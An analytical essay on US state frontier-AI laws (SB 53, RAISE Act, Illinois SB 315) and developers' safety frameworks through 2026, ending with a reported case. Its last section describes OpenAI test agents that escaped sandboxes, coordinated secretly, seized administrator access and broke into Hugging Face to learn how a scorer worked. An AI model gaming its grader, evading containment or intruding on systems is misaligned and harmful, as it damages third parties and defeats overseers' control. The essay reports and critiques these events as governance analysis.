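The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer calling the police after discovering that its model had helped somebody develop a biological weapon. But if nobody has released the weapon or been hurt, that discovery doesn't fit any of the first three categories, and it fits the category on deception only if the model also deceived its developer. Otherwise, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to call the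 police, though a responsible company surely would.

A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The EU's Code of Practice requires much more detail. In California, a developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

The OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. Both can file through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The law doesn't require any of them to investigate or make the developer change anything.

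Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the OES must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, which the committee expected the public to see too. The summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that could endanger public safety. It must also be anonymized, which is difficult with so few frontier developers, so it may not contain much.

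The state also receives some information without an incident. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must send the OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models every three months, unless it notifies the OES of another reasonable schedule. Under the July bill, developers would have published these assessments. Under the law, only OES staff with a specific need to know can read the summaries, and the provision for passing reports to other authorities doesn't mention the summaries.

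These summaries could be the most useful part of the system, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can. But the duty covers only assessments the company carries out, and the law sets no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that this gives companies a reason to assess their models less thoroughly, since a thorough assessment gives them more to report.

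### Who must report, and who can be fined

SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents, whatever their revenue. The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. In their September letter, the trade groups describe the bill as covering models only if their developers have at least $500 million in revenue, which is wrong for incident reporting.

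But the section on penalties applies only to large frontier developers, which can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid a fatal incident would break the law without facing this fine.

The duty also covers only incidents involving frontier models. A company with one model above the computing threshold and another just below it must report incidents involving the first, but the law only encourages it to report those involving the second. This gap matters more as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. The July bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers were covered. Under the enacted law, California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, starting by January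 2027, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

A $1 million fine gives a large company little reason to report a doubtful case, though its reputation may also be at stake. If a model's deception leaves evidence only on the developer's own systems, the state might have a 5% chance of discovering it and then a 33% chance of proving all five conditions. The expected penalty for not reporting would be about $16,500, probably less than lawyers would charge to assess the incident.

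Employees could make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law and tell the Attorney General. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover outside testers and auditors.

For these employees, the law defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include theft of weights that causes loss of property. Since "property" can be intangible, the stolen weights might themselves count as the loss. But this definition only helps decide which employees are protected, so it doesn't oblige the developer to report the theft. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft.

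### Published frameworks become enforceable

SB 53 gives legal force to commitments that developers had previously made voluntarily. Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

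Unlike most of the other late changes, adding the words "comply with" made the bill stronger. The July version required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol. Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of testing by outside experts before any release, and the company stops the tests after three days to beat a competitor. Before 2026, critics could complain about the broken promise, but now the Attorney General can take the company to court over it.

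A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The Attorney General can compare these disclosures with what the developer promised.

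But the company still decides what to promise. The law doesn't set any capability threshold or require a pause, and it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards." SB 1047 would have required protocols objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check, and the July version of SB 53 would have had auditors identify any passage too unclear to enforce. Neither requirement became law, so a company now takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than by making vague ones.

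A company can also change its framework, so the Attorney General can enforce a promise only until the company withdraws it. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's 2023 policy required publication before a change took effect, but SB 53 appears to let a company loosen its framework on 1 March, act under the new version on 2 March and publish it on 31 March. If the company releases a new model in the meantime, its disclosures must still be truthful, which limits how well it could hide the change.

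The trade groups had objected in July to such detailed commitments because a company might discover a better safeguard than the one it had published. The right to amend largely addresses that concern. It also permits the reclassification that early critics of voluntary commitments feared, although the company must now justify the change publicly.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a stricter form. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences and, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required independent audits.

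New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought most of the Act into line with California's law.

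The main remaining difference is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls this one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, and says that the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. If so, a slow internal investigation could delay the report by more than the 12 days between New York's deadline and California's. The report contains the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

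New York, like California, requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents but focuses enforcement on large ones, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office could clarify terms such as "deceptive techniques" without new legislation, though it probably couldn't remove the requirement of death or injury from the other categories.

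Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law sets the same 72-hour deadline, with 24 hours for urgent cases (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). It also restores the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require them every year. The auditors will check whether each company has followed its own published framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could discover a breach of the framework that the Attorney General would never have heard about, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

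| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Start of incident reporting | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
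| Start of framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Two law firms describe the Illinois law's start dates differently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and that the framework and audit duties follow later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028. On either account, California's law was the only one of the three in force during the incidents of 2026.

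Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Companies therefore don't have to classify each event three times, but an event outside California's definition also falls outside the other two, regardless of the shorter deadlines and the audits.

### The argument over a narrow rule

Supporters of a light rule see it as a way to learn before regulating more heavily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence through structured disclosure without halting the development of a valuable technology. Anthropic supported the bill in a letter to the legislature, preferring disclosure to SB 1047's technical requirements. It argued that the law would hold every large developer to practices the leading ones already followed, so competition would not push them to cut back on safety.

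The trade groups also had more specific reasons to keep the reporting duty narrow. They argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a developer that releases its model's weights can't monitor what other people do with modified copies. They also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error. The problem of modified copies is a good reason to limit a developer's duty to incidents it could reasonably know about. The objection to the deadline is weaker, because SB 53 requires only a short statement and lets the developer amend it.

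Critics think the enacted law is too weak to provide the evidence its supporters want. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers have to report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will mostly receive reports of events it already knows about. They have called for amendments, and would require developers to report the most serious events, such as theft of a model, even when nobody has been hurt.

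The critics have the better argument on stolen weights and loss of control. The July version of SB 53 made theft of weights reportable even without an injury, and Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, praised its set of incidents as "tightly defined". A rule can therefore be narrow without requiring harm. Because each report is so short, a lower threshold would also add little work for companies.

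The July wording was too broad, since "unauthorized access" could have included an employee opening the wrong folder. Legislators could have fixed that by requiring a report only when someone copied or changed the weights without permission.

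## 2025–2026: models reach the thresholds and developers rewrite the commitments

The exact wording of a company's thresholds hardly mattered in 2024, because models still failed most of the easy tests, but in 2025 they began to pass them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous, as supporters of if-then commitments had hoped. But developers kept rewriting the commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

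### Acting without proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required stronger safeguards when the company failed to show that a model was safe, even if it hadn't found the model to be dangerous. By then "ASL-2" and "ASL-3" referred to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. To keep a model under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to identify the likely threats and produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills to carry them out. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get much more out of the model, and forecast how the results might change before the next tests. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards.

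The difference is large when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose testers estimate a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rule that requires safeguards if testers are 90% confident that the model can do this wouldn't apply, but a rule that requires them unless testers are 90% confident that it can't would. The stricter rule will sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model, but it gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, because a poorly tested model will need the safeguards. But Anthropic's policy didn't specify how much confidence was enough, so the company still had a lot of discretion.

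Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to trigger this rule. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model on some related tasks, including acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to the two models' system card (their safety report).

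The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. It focused on these because someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions, and one leaked answer would be of little use. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered three other kinds.

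Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

This is the best example of a commitment working as intended. Anthropic spent money on safeguards before the release, without waiting for proof or for an accident. In February 2026 it said the policy had led it to build better classifiers. By then it still had no clear answer on the biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial had produced ambiguous results. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

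### The edit eight days before the release

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who has access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process model weights.

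Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to use a universal jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. It also argued that a model that automates AI research is dangerous mainly because of what it might do inside the company.

Critics pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could request access, and hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a large share of the technical staff had access, the exclusion was not minor. Critics also worried that the security measures Anthropic had ready might not have met the old standard. That is possible, but the timing of the edit doesn't prove it, because the policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic could have used those until the edit took effect.

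The edit is an unusual form of reclassification because it changed the response the rule required, while the threshold stayed the same and Opus 4 still triggered the rule. Anthropic followed its own procedure by publishing the change, but that procedure set no minimum time between loosening a safeguard and relying on the looser version.

Anthropic also dropped an older promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company released Opus 4 without publicly defining ASL-4, and quoted a spokesperson who called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had already announced in March 2025 that it would no longer keep to this order. It had also published the capability thresholds that would lead to ASL-4, so it could test whether Opus 4 had reached them, but it had not worked out what it would have to do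 if a model did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach their own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 beta version in April, keeps only two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have strong security and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI handles through its usage policies.

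In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and other software for its user, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in cybersecurity. Both times, it said it lacked definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, describes this as the company's practice when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

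The Preparedness Framework doesn't require such caution. It calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and lets OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group ask for more research when the tests are unclear. OpenAI therefore did more in these two cases than the framework required, and could return to a less cautious approach without violating it.

In its mid-2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which serves as an early warning. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, but that a revised version might within months. Its framework required a response plan, and the company said it was putting one in place and speeding up work on safeguards. This was a sensible use of the early warning, but outsiders had little to check, because a plan is much harder to verify than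 a safeguard that users can try to defeat.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Finding | Could not rule out the threshold | Passed the early warning | Treated as High, as a precaution | Treated as High, as a precaution |
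| Required response | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | A response plan | Security and misuse safeguards | The same, plus disputed safeguards for internal use |
| Who judged | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own staff and governance bodies | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

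Outside testers contributed evidence in some of these cases, but no outsider decided in any of them whether the model had reached the threshold.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. If such a model were also skilled at hacking and OpenAI's staff used it throughout the company, it might escape its sandbox or disable the software that monitors it.

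Shortly after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog group the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Based on indirect tests, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

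The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't make them depend on it. A separate entry calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. OpenAI can reasonably answer that this entry concerns long-range autonomy, and that a safeguard is pointless where the risk doesn't exist.

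Even so, the framework already covers models that can't act autonomously. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. OpenAI would have to support that argument with evidence in a safeguards report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to assess it. OpenAI, however, reads the framework as not requiring the report for a model without long-range autonomy.

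OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on the lack of positive evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the safeguards.

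California's Attorney General appears to have taken no public action. A court might hesitate to penalise OpenAI for an ambiguity in its own text. But a regulator would reward unclear drafting if it let the company resolve every ambiguity in its own favour.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may make a similar complaint harder to bring in future. OpenAI names it, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document SB 53 requires. Its middle tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Preparedness Framework's High level but omits the rule on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Its top tier matches the Critical level but omits the duty to halt development. Under this framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

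If the Attorney General can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's most specific promises are still voluntary. Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. Separating the documents is reasonable because the laws define catastrophic risk differently than the companies' policies do, but it means SB 53 may make fewer of the companies' commitments enforceable than its supporters expected.

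### When a competitor is less careful

Both companies had reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly. Anthropic's 2023 clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but by 2025 the company had broadened it considerably. In 2026 it replaced the clause with commitments that work in the opposite direction.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 |
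|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show strong safety |
| Effect | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards | Anthropic may reduce its safeguards | Anthropic must delay if its own safety isn't good enough |
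| Limits | No meaningful increase in overall risk; OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and says publicly what it has changed | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and urges the US government to regulate | Applies only to highly capable models |

OpenAI's clause is the stricter of the two from 2025 because OpenAI must rigorously confirm what a rival has done, while Anthropic could have acted on what it expected a rival to do. OpenAI must also keep stronger safeguards than the rival, although this limits it little if the rival has hardly any.

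A competitor can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make weapons, the group could conclude that OpenAI's model adds little danger and needs less protection. The framework would not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, because that rule applies only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements.

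Anthropic's 2026 commitments include two promises to delay. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if it can say that all its rivals are safe. Neither covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so.

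### Anthropic drops the pause

Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security and couldn't provide it, it had to pause training of any equally capable or stronger model until it could. Anthropic had met that standard by February 2026, and it dropped the duty to pause shortly before compliance was likely to become harder. The duty would next have mattered at ASL-4, which Anthropic expected to require protection against theft by governments.

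Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, but protection against governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the pause, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals on which it would grade itself.

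Like Karnofsky, Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of AI development. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak case for action, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to put some of the necessary safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against attacks by the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

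Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to prefer it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and that the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

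Critics object that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. Version 2.2 of the policy opened by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund accept this criticism. They also accept that a pause would have drawn far more attention to the danger than a report that the risk is too high but the release is justified anyway.

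Williams and Freund compare three options but omit a fourth, in which Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide when the escape clause applied. That would have limited the temptation to understate the risk without forcing the company to stop while its rivals carried on. Williams and Freund do suggest smaller additions, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals and a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

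### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic changed its rule on AI systems that do research or act autonomously more often than any other.

| Version | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Passing half of a set of autonomy tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tasks of the same length, now a "checkpoint" | More testing and faster preparation |
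| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Security research, fuller monitoring of AI development and Risk Reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, measured by overall AI progress and not by researchers' productivity | Broadly the same |
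| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but not if overall progress is steady or slowing | Broadly the same |

Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The 2023 threshold was a placeholder, and Anthropic later concluded that a model that could do a few hours of programming didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. But version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold only two weeks after Anthropic announced, on 10 February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. In that announcement, Anthropic also said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

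Little protection disappeared immediately, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which covered much of what the written case would have contained. The larger loss came from a change in the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act if it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, whereas version 3.0's threshold for automated research applies once Anthropic determines that a model has the capability.

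The July change made the threshold even harder to reach. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model doesn't cross it if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Suppose progress used to run at 100 units a year, but would now be only 25 without AI tools because other sources of improvement have run out. If AI tools quadruple it, progress is back to 100, so the threshold doesn't apply, although three-quarters of the progress depends on AI.

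Anthropic says the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which a steady total gives no reason to expect. This reasoning makes more sense for forecasting than for oversight, because a company that relies on AI for most of its research needs to know whether it can trust that AI at any speed. A separate threshold for sabotage covers part of this concern, but it mainly commits Anthropic to describing the risk. In version 3.0, the measure of automated research also helped determine when outside review was compulsory and when the commitments about competitors applied, so a higher threshold could delay those as well.

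### What the Risk Reports deliver

Anthropic tried out the risk report format before the policy required it. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, which had worked on Anthropic's original policy, saw unredacted drafts and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

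The first regular report appeared with version 3.0. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research, then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An outside reviewer was therefore publicly commenting on the company's reasoning while the company could still revise the text, which none of the 2023 policies had provided for.

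In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed several of its own lapses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either lapse.

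Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so its choice between the two ratings rested partly on judgement. Outside reviewers with the unredacted report can test that judgement, but version 3.0 required their review only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a model that could dramatically accelerate research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, which made the process less dependent on management.

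Employees are another check, because they can compare the unredacted report with the public one and object if the public one omits something important. Under Version 3.0, the unredacted report went to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to give it to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. These are reasonable concerns, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

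Even an honest Risk Report doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on the risk, whereas the old policy specified a response to a finding. If Anthropic found in a report that the danger was high, it would have to explain why the benefits justified continuing. If that explanation relied heavily on other developers being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust would also have to approve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

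In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. This was stricter than anything its commitments had required it to do. Selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyber operations, but listed them as a capability to keep assessing and mentioned phased releases as something to consider. Version 3.0 doesn't include cyberattacks among its thresholds, and Anthropic's summary of the changes in version 3.1, which was in force at the time of the restriction, doesn't mention adding them. Williams and Freund had noticed the omission a month earlier and suggested that Anthropic might no longer expect such attacks to be catastrophic.

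The law didn't clearly require the restriction either. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework but sets no capability limit. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep systemic risks, including those from cyberattacks, at an acceptable level, but each developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. OpenAI would probably have rated a similar model High in cybersecurity, and its framework would then have required safeguards against misuse before release. Limiting access to trusted users is one of the safeguards the framework allows, so OpenAI could have restricted the release to comply with its framework.

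The case supports Karnofsky's argument for discretion, since the company acted on a danger that its thresholds had missed. But a restriction that no rule requires can end whenever the company chooses. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This may have been a good decision, but Anthropic had not committed in advance to any test that the safeguards had to pass.

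The release of Mythos Preview also led to a complaint about disclosure. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant extra risks. Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP* summarises a LessWrong analysis arguing that Anthropic had probably broken the disclosure requirement, because launch partners received the model weeks before the public announcement and no discussion appeared in the meantime.

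The complaint depends on whether a release to selected partners counts as public or internal, and the policy didn't clearly provide for anything in between. If it counts as public, the discussion was late, but if it counts as internal, the deadline depends on when Anthropic made its determination, as with the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its rules on updates between Risk Reports, without saying whether the complaint had prompted the change.

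## July 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside California's reporting rule

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. The state's emergency office later judged that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, so the public learned of it only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

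### From the first message to the disclosure

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model working by itself) has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. It also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

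Many of the tasks may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

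Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many agents could already produce the proof they needed, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the proof, so they gained nothing from the attack.

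| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices activity of this kind late in the month |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings the service down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
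| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erased the messages; agents start a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details, break into its servers and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, and agents turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
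| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models |

OpenAI had warning signs well before the attack. But the managers who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, and OpenAI resumed the tests once it had fixed the security problems it understood. The company has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It has also adopted something close to a tripwire. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

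Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and login details. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) named its own models and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". By then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already published and the police were involved. In the earlier model of when a company gains by filing, Hugging Face had made it more likely that OpenAI would be found out.

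### The categories that require harm

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories, and three of them depend on harm that did not occur here.

The agents took some private data and login details from Hugging Face, but neither company has reported an injury. Even if the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights, the theft would not have qualified without a death or injury.

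The loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury, so the incident doesn't qualify, whether or not OpenAI had lost control in the legal sense. Otherwise, this category seems to describe the incident better. The agents left their sandboxes, went far beyond their task and spent days in another company's systems before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" that loss of control is now possible.

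The category for catastrophes requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines, replace login details and bring in outside specialists, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and nobody has suggested that it came close to $1 billion.

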